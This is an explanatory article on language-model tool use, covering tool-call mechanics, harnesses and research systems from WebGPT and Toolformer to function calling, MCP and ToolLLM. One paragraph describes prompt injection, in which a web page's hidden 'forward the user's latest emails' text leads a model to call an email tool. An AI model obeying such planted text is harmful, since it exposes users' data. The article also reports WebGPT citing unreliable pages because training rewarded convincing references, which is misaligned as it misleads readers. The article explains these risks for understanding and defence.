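# Tool use in language models: how it emerged across model generations and what it adds to general capability

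## How a language model calls a tool

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Tool use, also known as tool calling or function calling, connects such a model to other programs, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a file system. The model writes a short structured request, and separate software carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. Nathan Lambert's lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* traces the technique from its beginnings, when models called a calculator, to coding assistants that read files, edit them and run tests in one long chain of calls.

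### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a short run of digits. From all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is therefore a product of single predictions:

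$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This holds the user's request, any instructions and whatever the model has written so far. Everything else that shapes the answer is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Many models also write a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that comes before an answer or an action. It consists of ordinary tokens, and it helps because the model can use them when predicting later tokens.

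This design leaves three gaps, and *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) matches each to a remedy. Search supplies information newer than the training data, program execution makes arithmetic precise, and links to external systems let the model act. Lambert gives examples of the first and third gaps in *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of his textbook on model training. A model whose training data end before the last election can't reliably answer "Who is the president today?", though one search would settle it. A model asked to move all the research papers in a downloads folder into another folder, renamed by date, can describe the move but can't carry it out without a tool.

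Models that do well at advanced mathematics can still get long arithmetic wrong, partly because they write answers from left to right. Suppose a user wants the product of 48,271,936 and 73,915,482. On paper, a person starts from the right and carries leftwards. A model that writes the answer directly has to start with the leftmost digit, before it has written down any of the carries that might change it. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can add to the difficulty. GPT-5's groups digits in threes from the left, so 48271936 becomes 482, 719 and 36, which does not line up with thousands and millions. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked seven models to add two numbers of equal length and reply with just the answer, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model without a code tool fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew,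 and GPT-5 did noticeably better when the length was a multiple of three. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores are out of date, but a model that writes the answer directly still has to write the digits in the opposite order to the carrying.

Multiplication is harder than addition. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures the difficulty, or load, of a product by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of non-zero digits. In its tests, accuracy often neared zero once the load passed 100. The example above has a load of 16 × 16 = 256. The models recognised the numbers more than 99% of the time on separate checks, so misreading does not explain the failures. A simple error model fits the decline. If each elementary operation fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of a correct result after $N$ operations is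 $(1-p)^N$. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products before any adding or carrying, so even at $p = 0.01$ the chance of getting all of those products right is about 53%.

A wrong answer is also hard for a reader to catch when it has the correct magnitude and a few wrong digits. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on 16,991 multiplications of at most three digits by four. The two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 solved 56.4% of them, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average.

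Exact arithmetic is still possible for a network without a tool. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares a model that fails at multi-digit multiplication after standard fine-tuning with one that succeeds after a different training procedure, because the second model learned to connect digits that are far apart. A model can also work through a calculation in a long chain of thought, but this can take thousands of tokens, while a tool call takes one line of code. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation. They told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the proprietary ones complied, so they treat those scores as an upper bound.

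### The multiplication, stage by stage

Before the user's question arrives, the developer describes the available tools in the prompt. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, works through a weather lookup. With the same fields, the description of a Python tool looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "python",
  "description": "Run Python code and return whatever it prints.",
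  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "code": {"type": "string", "description": "The code to run"}
    },
    "required": ["code"]
  }
}
```

This text is the only information the model is given about the tool. The schema, under `input_schema`, specifies the format a request must follow. The model is not shown the program that will do the work. The user's question follows in the same context window: "What is 48271936 × 73915482?"

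The model then generates tokens as usual. It may begin with a line of chain of thought, say "Two eight-digit numbers, so compute this with Python." Then comes the tool call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "python",
  "input": {"code": "print(48271936 * 73915482)"}
}
```

At this point the call is only text, which the model generated the same way it generates a sentence, and the tool has not run yet. Developers have ways to keep that text well formed. Lambert notes that production systems often use constrained decoding, in which the software rules out any next token that would break the schema.

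Generation stops once the model has written the call. OpenAI's guide to the text format of its openly downloadable gpt-oss models describes how this works at the token level. The vocabulary includes a special token used only to end a tool call and a different one that ends a finished answer. When the tool-call token appears, the software running the model halts it. The model does no computation while the tool runs. The text so far is stored, and the next run starts from that text with the tool's result added.

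A harness is the software around a model that runs its tool calls and controls what information the model receives and keeps between steps. Here, the harness reads the name `python`, extracts the code, runs it and captures the output. The result depends partly on the environment where the code runs. For example, the Python tool that OpenAI describes for gpt-oss is a notebook that keeps its variables from one call to the next and stops any run after 120 seconds. A harness can also refuse a call or require a person's approval before running it.

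The output goes back into the context:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_01",
  "content": "3568043416513152"
}
```

The identifier ties the result to its call, which matters when a model has made several calls at once, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. The harness then sends the tool description and the question to the model again, along with the call and the result. OpenAI's guide says the chain of thought from before the call should also be included, since the model is only partway through its reasoning. Once the model has given a final answer, developers should normally drop the old chain of thought.

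With the result in its context, the model continues:

```text
48,271,936 × 73,915,482 = 3,568,043,416,513,152
```

Python did the multiplication, so the model only had to call the tool and copy sixteen digits. Either step can fail. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. It was the only system in their comparison that stayed accurate on long sums, and its remaining errors occurred when it skipped the tool or miscopied the output.

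A longer task repeats the cycle. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop that continues as long as the model's response ends in a tool call. Each pass adds at least one round trip between the model and the software, and for a trivial question the wait can outweigh the benefit. Developers can run the calls on their own machines, or the model's provider can run common tools such as web search on its servers and return the finished answer.

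Models learn this behaviour in training. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful examples with certain standard tool schemas, and that Claude calls those tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same thing. One training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model tries many tasks, an automatic check marks each result, and training makes the behaviour behind correct results more likely. For the multiplication, the check would compare the model's answer with the correct sixteen-digit product. With tools, Lambert explains, the reward usually arrives only after a sequence of calls and results. Trainers typically exclude the tool's output from the calculation that updates the weights, so that the model learns to write `print(48271936 * 73915482)` and not to predict what Python will print.

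### What tools do, and what the harness does unasked

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a tool call as

$$\text{Exec}(d,u;s)\rightarrow(f,s')$$

where $d$ is the tool, $u$ the arguments, $s$ the state of the environment before the call, $f$ the feedback that the model gets to read, and $s'$ the state afterwards. The notation is useful because it separates what a call reveals from what it changes.

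A tool that informs, such as a web search or a database query, returns feedback and leaves the state unchanged ($s' = s$), so the model can retry a poor query and lose only time. A tool that computes is usually similar, though the notebook in the example would keep any variables the code had set. A tool that stores, such as a file editor or a notes file, changes the state on purpose so that a later step can read it. A tool that acts, by clicking through a website in a browser or running commands in a shell (the text interface to an operating system), changes things that other people and programs depend on, and some of its effects, such as a sent email, can't be undone. These categories describe uses more than products, since one shell can search a disk, run a calculation, save a note and delete a directory.

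Models can also receive outside information without calling a tool. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents using the user's question and pastes the best matches into the prompt before the model starts its response. A model with a search tool decides when to search, writes the query, reads the results, and can search again with a better query. Hu and colleagues place WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to gather evidence for its answers, in this second category. A user may see the same cited answer with either method.

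A harness also manages context without a request from the model, through compaction. Search results and program output pile up quickly, and a long task can fill the context window. The harness then replaces the older part of the history with a summary so that the work can continue. The summary can omit details that the model needs later. If it says "computed the product" and leaves out the digits, the model has to run the code again, unless it已 saved the number to a file with a storage tool and can read it back.

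Permissions, memory and compaction all belong to the harness, and Lambert's lecture draws the consequence for testing: a benchmark score belongs to a model and a harness together, because the same model behaves very differently inside different ones. (Tool descriptions, by contrast, have a common format in the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets one tool serve many models.)

### Success once, success every time, and "general" intelligence

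Because software usually picks tokens partly at random, the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers report this in two ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

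If a model solves a task 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds (pass@5) is about 99%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is about 8%. Pass@5 is the relevant measure when a checker can pick out a correct attempt, as when a program verifies a mathematical proof. If a model issues refunds to customers, every attempt needs to be right, so pass^5 is the relevant measure.

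Claims about "general intelligence" need the same care, because people use the phrase in at least three senses. The first is breadth of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, memory, language and arithmetic, with no large gaps. The second is how efficiently a system learns new skills, meaning how little experience it needs to handle a new kind of problem. The third is economic, the ability to do most of the work that people do.

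The multiplication example means something different under each reading. On the first, researchers dispute whether a model that gets its digits from Python has fixed a weakness in its arithmetic or hidden it. For someone who cares about skill acquisition, the product matters little, and the question is how readily the model would learn to use an unfamiliar tool. An employer would want the right sixteen digits and would probably expect the model to use Python, just as they would expect an accountant to use a calculator.

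## 2021 to early 2023: search, calculators and code attached to language models

In 2021 language models had no way to make other software run a web search. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only web browser and trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to use it.

### A browser made of text

At each step the model reads a text summary of the browser's state, including the question and the part of the page in view, and replies with one command. `Search` sends a query to Bing, `Clicked on link` opens a page, and other commands scroll, go back or find a phrase. `Quote` saves a passage as a reference, and `End: Answer` stops the browsing. Any other text does nothing but still counts towards the limit of 100 actions. Each step starts with a fresh context, so the summary is the only record of earlier steps. When the browsing ends, the model receives the question with its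 saved passages and writes an answer from them.

GPT-3 could not use the browser without further training, because its original training had not covered the format of valid commands. The researchers therefore had people answer about 6,000 questions using a graphical version of the browser, then fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued its training) to predict the commands those people had issued. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations.

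A model that copies people is unlikely to become much better than they are, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person chose the better of two answers to the same question. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest.

Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, counting ties as half. They preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, but that comparison is weaker evidence because Reddit users were writing for a different purpose. Their answers also looked different enough that judges could probably tell which was which.

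Much of the improvement over imitation alone came from generating several answers and choosing the best. Judges preferred the best of 64 answers, as scored by a reward model, to a single answer from the same imitation-trained model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was 58%, and adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 selection helped little. Best-of-64 selection resembles the pass@k setting, but with a learned reward model in place of an exact checker.

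On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. In one failure, it affirmed that the power of thought can make a wish come true and cited a web page as support. Its training rewarded references that judges found convincing, even if those references were unreliable.

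### Worked examples instead of training

Larger models made few-shot prompting possible. A researcher puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern, without further training or any change to its parameters. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used this method to mix chain of thought with tool calls in PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions that the environment accepts, ReAct enlarges it to

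$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}=\mathcal{A}\cup\mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible pieces of text. A thought is an action from $\mathcal{L}$. It changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it stays in the context, where it affects the next prediction.

For factual questions, the researchers gave PaLM three commands. `Search` returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, `Lookup` finds the next sentence on that page containing a phrase, and `Finish` submits an answer. One of the examples they wrote for the prompt asks whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. In condensed form it runs:

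| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I only need to find out whom Milhouse is named after. | `Search[Milhouse]` | He is a recurring character in *The Simpsons*. |
| That doesn't say, so I could look for "named after". | `Lookup[named after]` | His name comes from President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. |
| The answer is Richard Nixon. | `Finish[Richard Nixon]` | |

The second thought is the useful one here because it improves the request after the first search fails to answer the question.

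On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct gave the exact expected answer 27.4% of the time. The model scored 25.7% when it called tools without writing thoughts and 29.4% when it used chain of thought without tools, so access to Wikipedia had made it slightly less accurate. Yao and colleagues read about 50 failures each from ReAct and chain of thought. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. ReAct's failures more often came from other reasoning errors (47% against 16%), such as repeating the same thought and action in a loop. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful.

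ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting failed in different enough ways that combining them helped. When ReAct ran out of steps, the researchers fell back on a majority vote among 21 chains of thought. This raised accuracy on HotpotQA to 35.1%, compared with 33.4% for the vote alone. Systems trained specifically for HotpotQA scored 67.5%.

ReAct did better on tasks where the model had to take actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with goals such as examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. ReAct completed 71% of 134 unseen games with the best of six prompts. Prompts without thoughts reached 45% at best, and BUTLER, a system trained to imitate 100,000 expert games for each type of task, reached 37%. ReAct averaged 57% across the six prompts, so the choice of examples alone changed the result considerably.

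*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in games like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task being tested, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. In its experiments, small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, hurt performance. Resemblance alone can't explain why PaLM scored 71% with thoughts and 45% without them, because both prompts used the same example games. But ReAct's dependence on similar examples makes the 71% poor evidence that it could plan in an unfamiliar kind of task.

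### Letting Python finish the sum

ReAct returns each result to the model before the next step. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, tried something simpler. The model writes a whole program, Python runs it once, and whatever comes out is the answer. The model never reads the output. If Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the model might write:

```python
starting_money = 23
bagel_total = 5 * 3
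answer = starting_money - bagel_total
```

The model still has to understand the problem and set up the calculation in code, but Python does the arithmetic. OpenAI's code-writing model Codex solved 72.0% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this way, compared with 65.6% using chain of thought. Both methods used worked examples in the prompt.

The gap was much wider with large numbers. Gao and colleagues made a harder version of the test, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. PAL solved 61.2% and chain of thought 23.1%, according to the paper's main results table (the running text gives 61.5% and 20.1%). To check whether the larger numbers had disrupted the model's reasoning, the researchers compared 25 of its chain-of-thought solutions with its solutions to the original questions. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical,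 so the main problem was arithmetic, as it was for the models that failed at long multiplication.

Another experiment tested whether writing in code was enough by itself. The model saw similar Python examples but had to work out the program's result without running it. Its GSM8K score fell to 23.2%, far below its score with ordinary chain of thought, so the gain depended on the interpreter. Adding a simple calculator to Codex's chain of thought had helped less, gaining only 2.3 points in earlier experiments by other researchers.

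On easier problems, repeated attempts could provide some of the same benefit as Python. When Codex answered each GSM8K question 40 times and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose to 78.0% with chain of thought and 80.4% with PAL. Voting presumably corrected some of the arithmetic errors. But it requires 40 runs per question, and it might not help with seven-digit numbers, where a model may rarely reach the right answer.

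Python can also calculate the wrong thing perfectly. PAL still failed on nearly two in five GSM-Hard questions.

### Models that generate their own examples

Writing demonstrations by hand is slow, and prompts have room for only a few. In *TALM*, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) had a model produce most of its own demonstrations. They started with T5, a family of Google models, and supplied only 150 demonstrations of tool use for one of their tests, a set of real search questions called Natural Questions. After training on these, the model attempted many more questions with known answers. The researchers added the sequences of query, result and answer that ended correctly to the training set, then trained the model again. Performance kept improving over three rounds.

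Parisi and colleagues describe this loop as a special case of reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The loop works only for tasks with known answers. Developers applied this kind of reinforcement learning on a far larger scale in 2025 and 2026.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) got around that restriction by judging a tool call useful if its result made the following text easier to predict. A language model can test this on any document, without an answer key. The team, mostly at Meta, used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system.

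#### Proposing and running calls

For each tool, the researchers wrote a prompt containing a few passages with tool calls inserted. Given this prompt and a new passage, GPT-J assigned each position a probability that a call would start there. At each position where this probability was above a threshold, the model wrote several candidate calls.

Schick and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Pittsburgh is also known as the Steel City". Just before "the Steel City", the model generates two questions for the question-answering tool: what other name Pittsburgh has, and which country it is in. The software runs both and gets "Steel City" and "United States".

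#### Keeping only the calls that help

The filter measures how well the model predicts the real continuation of the passage. For a call at position $i$, with some extra text $\mathbf{z}$ placed in front of the passage, the loss is

$$L_i(\mathbf{z})=-\sum_{j=i}^{n}w_{j-i}\log p(x_j\mid \mathbf{z},x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

A lower loss means a better prediction. The weights $w$ are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15 for the next five tokens and zero after that. They favour calls placed right where the information is needed.

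The procedure computes this loss in three situations. $L_i^+$ is the loss when $\mathbf{z}$ contains the call and its result. $L_i^-$ is the smaller of two other losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. The call survives only if

$$L_i^- - L_i^+\geq\tau_f$$

where $\tau_f$ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool.

Here is how that could work for Pittsburgh, using invented probabilities. The example treats "the", "Steel" and "City" each as a single token at the end of the text, so only the first three weights apply.

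| Extra text in front | P(the) | P(Steel) | P(City) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.56 |
| Other-name question, no answer | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Other-name question, "Steel City" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Country question, no answer | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1.56 |
| Country question, "United States" | 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.6 | 1.62 |

For the first row, the calculation is

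$$-\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 0.5+\tfrac{4}{15}\ln 0.01+\tfrac{1}{5}\ln 0.6\right)\approx 1.56$$

For the other-name question, $L_i^-$ is 1.38, the smaller of 1.56 and 1.38, and $L_i^+$ is 0.15. The difference is 1.23, so the call passes a threshold of 1.0. For the country question, the difference is 1.56 − 1.62 = −0.06, so the filter discards the call.

The row with a question and no answer matters because a question can contain a hint. In this example, just asking about another name makes "Steel" slightly more likely. Taking the smaller loss avoids crediting the tool with that increase.

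Better prediction is only a proxy for usefulness. Among the calls that Schick and colleagues list, a question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the text states that length, scores 2.08. A pointless division of 85 by 23, in a sentence about 85 patients who made up 23% of a group, scores −0.02. But a search for "Fast train success" scores 0.92, even though it returned facts about an unrelated pop single, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps it and only a stricter one, such as 1.0, removes it.

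#### Training on the survivors

The researchers put the surviving calls and their results back into the original passages and fine-tuned GPT-J on them as ordinary text. The method needs a lot of text. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

The researchers then evaluated Toolformer on a range of tests with no worked examples in the prompt. To encourage tool calls, they let the model start one whenever the marker that opens a call was among the ten most likely next tokens. They also limited it to one call per question. The table gives scores in per cent, and its GPT-3 scores are for the full-size model with 175 billion parameters.

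| Test | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (maths) | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS (maths) | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| T-REx (missing facts) | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Natural Questions | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

With a calculator, the small model beat one about 25 times its size at maths. The first column is the fairer comparison because it shows the same weights with the tools turned off. GPT-3 was a weak baseline under these conditions. Gao and colleagues report that Codex scored 74.0% on ASDiv with worked examples but no chain of thought or tool. The scoring rules differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a large model with a better prompt could clearly score much higher than GPT-3's 14.0%.

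GPT-3 still outscored Toolformer on the two question-answering tests at the bottom of the table. For these tests, Toolformer relied on a basic Wikipedia search that often returned poor matches, and unlike WebGPT, it could not try a second query.

### What came from examples, scale and code

Researchers often call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it without specific training. Tool use in this period doesn't fit that description well, because all of these systems needed examples of it.

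| System | Model and parameters | Examples supplied | Use of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | GPT-3, up to 175 billion | About 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons | Training |
| TALM | T5, 220 million to 3 billion | 150 demonstrations for Natural Questions | Training |
| ReAct | PaLM, 540 billion | Six traces for HotpotQA | Prompt |
| PAL | Codex | A few worked programs per test | Prompt |
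| Toolformer | GPT-J, 6.7 billion | A few annotated passages per tool | Prompt that generates training data |

*Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), a survey from the same month as Toolformer, helps explain why examples worked so well for teaching tool use. A model can learn to call tools through ordinary token prediction, with no new training objective, and these models were already good at continuing patterns in text.

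The training examples also kept Toolformer from using one tool's output as another's input. The researchers had generated the calls for each tool independently, so no training passage contained such a chain. To find out which team a footballer plays for now, for example, the best plan is to get the date from the calendar and then ask about that year. Even with training on such chains, the limit of one call per question would have prevented this.

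The clearest evidence on how model size affects tool use comes from Schick and colleagues, who repeated the Toolformer procedure on smaller models, from 124 million parameters upwards, with three of the tools. Models below about 775 million parameters did roughly as well without tools as with them. Larger models did better with tools, and the benefit was still large at 6.7 billion parameters, even though performance without tools also improved with size. The exception was Wikipedia search, which helped smaller models too, perhaps because it is easy to use.

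That threshold comes from one method and one set of tests. A small model can use a tool if the tool is easy to use and the training is specific to the task. In TALM, a 220-million-parameter model with a search tool beat a 3-billion-parameter model without one on Natural Questions. Parisi and colleagues had trained the smaller model for that task, and its search index held only the Wikipedia passages that accompany the benchmark's questions, which makes the right passage much easier to find.

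The ReAct results also suggest that scale helped models pick up tool use from a handful of examples. At 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, prompting PaLM with ReAct examples gave the worst HotpotQA results of the four methods compared. After the researchers fine-tuned the same models on 3,000 successful traces generated with ReAct, it became the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version beat every prompted 62-billion-parameter one. A few thousand examples seem to have made up for much of the difference in size.

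WebGPT improved gradually with more demonstrations and parameters. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised its reward score by about 0.13, and doubling the model's parameters raised it by about 0.09. A reward difference of $r$ converts to a predicted preference rate of $1/(1+e^{-r})$, so judges would be expected to prefer the improved version about 53% and 52% of the time, respectively.

The evidence about code comes mainly from PAL. Chain of thought did better than PAL with text-davinci-001, an OpenAI model that was weak at programming. PAL did better with its successors, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and text-davinci-003 using PAL nearly matched Codex. An interpreter evidently helps only if the model can already write decent code. It is harder to tell whether training on code caused the difference, because Gao and colleagues compared existing models rather than training matched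 ones with and without code.

Replacing meaningful variable names with random characters and removing the comments made PAL perform worse than chain of thought on questions about coloured objects and dates. Neither change affects how Python runs the code, which suggests that the model relied on habits from human-written programs.

On the T-REx factual test, Toolformer tended to skip the tool on questions it could already answer, though no person had labelled which those were. Without extra encouragement to make calls, it used a tool on 40.3% of the questions. It scored 44.3% on the ones it answered alone, compared with 34.9% across all the questions when calls were disabled. On Web Questions, another factual test, the same comparison showed a difference of only one point. The pattern disappeared on both tests once the researchers pushed the model to call more often.

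## 2023 and 2024: tool calling becomes a standard feature

Toolformer and the other early research systems each used a few tools that the researchers had picked in advance. In March 2023 OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to tools built by other companies, including the travel site Expedia and the grocery service Instacart.

### Tools described in the prompt

An application programming interface (API) is a set of requests that one program accepts from another. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), a company offering a plugin had to supply an API, a specification of it in a standard format, and a short file describing the plugin. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT's software added this documentation to the model's context. The model could then call the API, even if the API had not existed when OpenAI trained the model. Toolformer, by contrast, needed training examples for each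 of its tools.

OpenAI ran two plugins itself, a text-based web browser and Code Interpreter. The browser, a successor to WebGPT, could only fetch pages, so the model could read websites but not fill in forms or buy anything. Code Interpreter ran Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. Unlike PAL, which ran one program and took its output as the answer, Code Interpreter kept its session open for the whole conversation, so each piece of code could build on the last. Users could also upload files for the model to analyse or convert.

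In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which let developers connect its models to functions in their own programs. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to detect when a request needs a function and to write arguments that fit the developer's schema. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison called the feature effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. ReAct used examples in the prompt to show models the format, whereas OpenAI trained its models to produce it.

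The function a model calls does not have to exist. A developer who wants a list of everyone mentioned in an article can describe a function called `extract_people_data`, ask the model to call it, and keep the arguments. The schema then serves only to make the output predictable.

Both announcements warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. A tool's output enters the same context as the user's request, so a web page containing "forward the user's latest emails to this address" could lead the model to call an email tool. OpenAI advised developers to use data only from trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before sending an email, posting online or making a purchase.

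### Screens and a shared protocol

Anthropic added tool use to its Claude 3 models in 2024, as a public beta in April and a general release in May. The design was close to OpenAI's.

Computer use, which Anthropic released in beta in October 2024 with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, removed the need for a separate API for each program. The harness sends the model a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as moving the cursor to a pair of pixel coordinates, clicking or typing, and the harness carries it out and takes another screenshot. This works with almost any software a person can operate on a screen. But cancelling a flight might take a dozen clicks, any of which could miss, instead of one call to an airline's API. Anthropic described the feature as experimental and error-prone when it launched.

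Developers still had to write a separate connection between each AI application and each service, so 10 applications and 20 services could require up to 200 connections. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol as an open standard. Each application and each service needs to support the protocol only once, which reduces the work in this example to 30 implementations.

A program called a server handles access to the service, and the application contains a matching client. When they connect, the client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and schema. The application passes these to the model like any other tool descriptions. If the model writes a call, the client forwards it to the server and returns the result. OpenAI had predicted open standards of this kind when it announced plugins, and had offered its own format as an early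 attempt. The protocol standardises the connection, but the model still has to choose the right tool and fill in the arguments correctly.

### Training data written by other models

In its announcement, OpenAI gave no details of the data behind function calling. Two research projects from the same year published their data, and both had used one language model to write training examples for another.

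*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, to turn user requests into API calls. The researchers started with 1,645 API calls from three online libraries of machine-learning models. Each call loads a particular model, such as an image classifier. They wrote 18 examples by hand. For each API, they gave GPT-4 three of these examples and the API's documentation, and asked it to write realistic user requests without naming the API. This produced ten requests per API, each paired with the correct call, which they used for fine-tuning.

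Patil and colleagues checked each call by converting the generated code into a syntax tree, which represents its structure, and looking for a match among the APIs in their dataset. Running the call would not have shown whether it was the right one, because dozens of models can classify an image. They counted a call that matched none of these APIs as a hallucination, meaning that the language model had invented a tool.

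The researchers tested the models with no documentation, with a page found by keyword search, and with the correct page. For TensorFlow Hub, one of the three libraries, the percentages of correct calls were:

| Model | No documentation | Page found by keyword search | Correct page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.8 | 54.2 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4 | 18.2 | 34.0 | 55.9 |
| Gorilla | 83.8 | 41.9 | 94.2 |

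The first score in the Gorilla row comes from a version of the model trained on requests alone, and the other two come from a version trained with the correct documentation attached to each request.

Without documentation, Gorilla was far ahead, largely because it named a nonexistent tool in only 5% of its answers, compared with 79% for GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 caught up when it was given the correct page of documentation, with no special training for these APIs. On this library, then, a page of documentation could provide much of what Gorilla gained from fine-tuning, as long as the search found the right page. The version of Gorilla trained with documentation became dependent on it and got no calls right when given only the request.

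These scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar tools, because Patil and colleagues divided pairs of requests and APIs between the training and test sets. An API in the test set could also have appeared in training with a different request. In a couple of examples, they did show that Gorilla could follow changes to documentation. When they edited a page to name a newer version of a model, or a different place to download it from, Gorilla's call changed to match. They did not report a success rate for this.

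In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) used a much larger and more varied collection. They gathered 53,190 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace covering subjects such as sports, finance and weather, and kept 16,464 after removing broken or unreliable ones. These belonged to 3,451 tools, since one tool can offer several APIs.

They then made the training data in two stages, both using ChatGPT:

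1. ChatGPT received the documentation for a small group of APIs and wrote requests that would need some of them. For requests involving several tools, the researchers chose two to five from the same category or collection, because randomly chosen tools rarely belong in one sensible request. This stage produced nearly 200,000 requests.
2. ChatGPT tried to fulfil each request through function calling, with the real APIs returning real responses. It could also call a function to give a final answer or one to give up. The researchers kept only the attempts that passed.

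ReAct follows a single path, so one bad call can spoil every step after it. Qin and colleagues instead used a depth-first search. When ChatGPT ended a path without a solution, the software returned to an earlier point and prompted it for a different next step. This produced 126,486 successful solutions from almost 470,000 API calls. They fine-tuned LLaMA on these solutions to create ToolLLaMA, and trained a separate search model to find relevant APIs for each request.

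Qin and colleagues report that ToolLLaMA performed about as well as ChatGPT and slightly worse than GPT-4. It could also use APIs it hadn't been trained on, given only their documentation. On Gorilla's test set, it performed about as well as Gorilla without training on any of the set's APIs or requests. This is better evidence of generalisation than Gorilla's results, because the APIs were new to the model and came from a different source.

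The main evaluation, however, relied on ChatGPT to judge whether each attempt had succeeded, because live APIs return different answers over time and many sequences of calls can satisfy the same request. ChatGPT agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time, so some plausible failures may have been counted as successes. ChatGPT had also generated ToolLLaMA's training examples.

### Voyager builds its own tools

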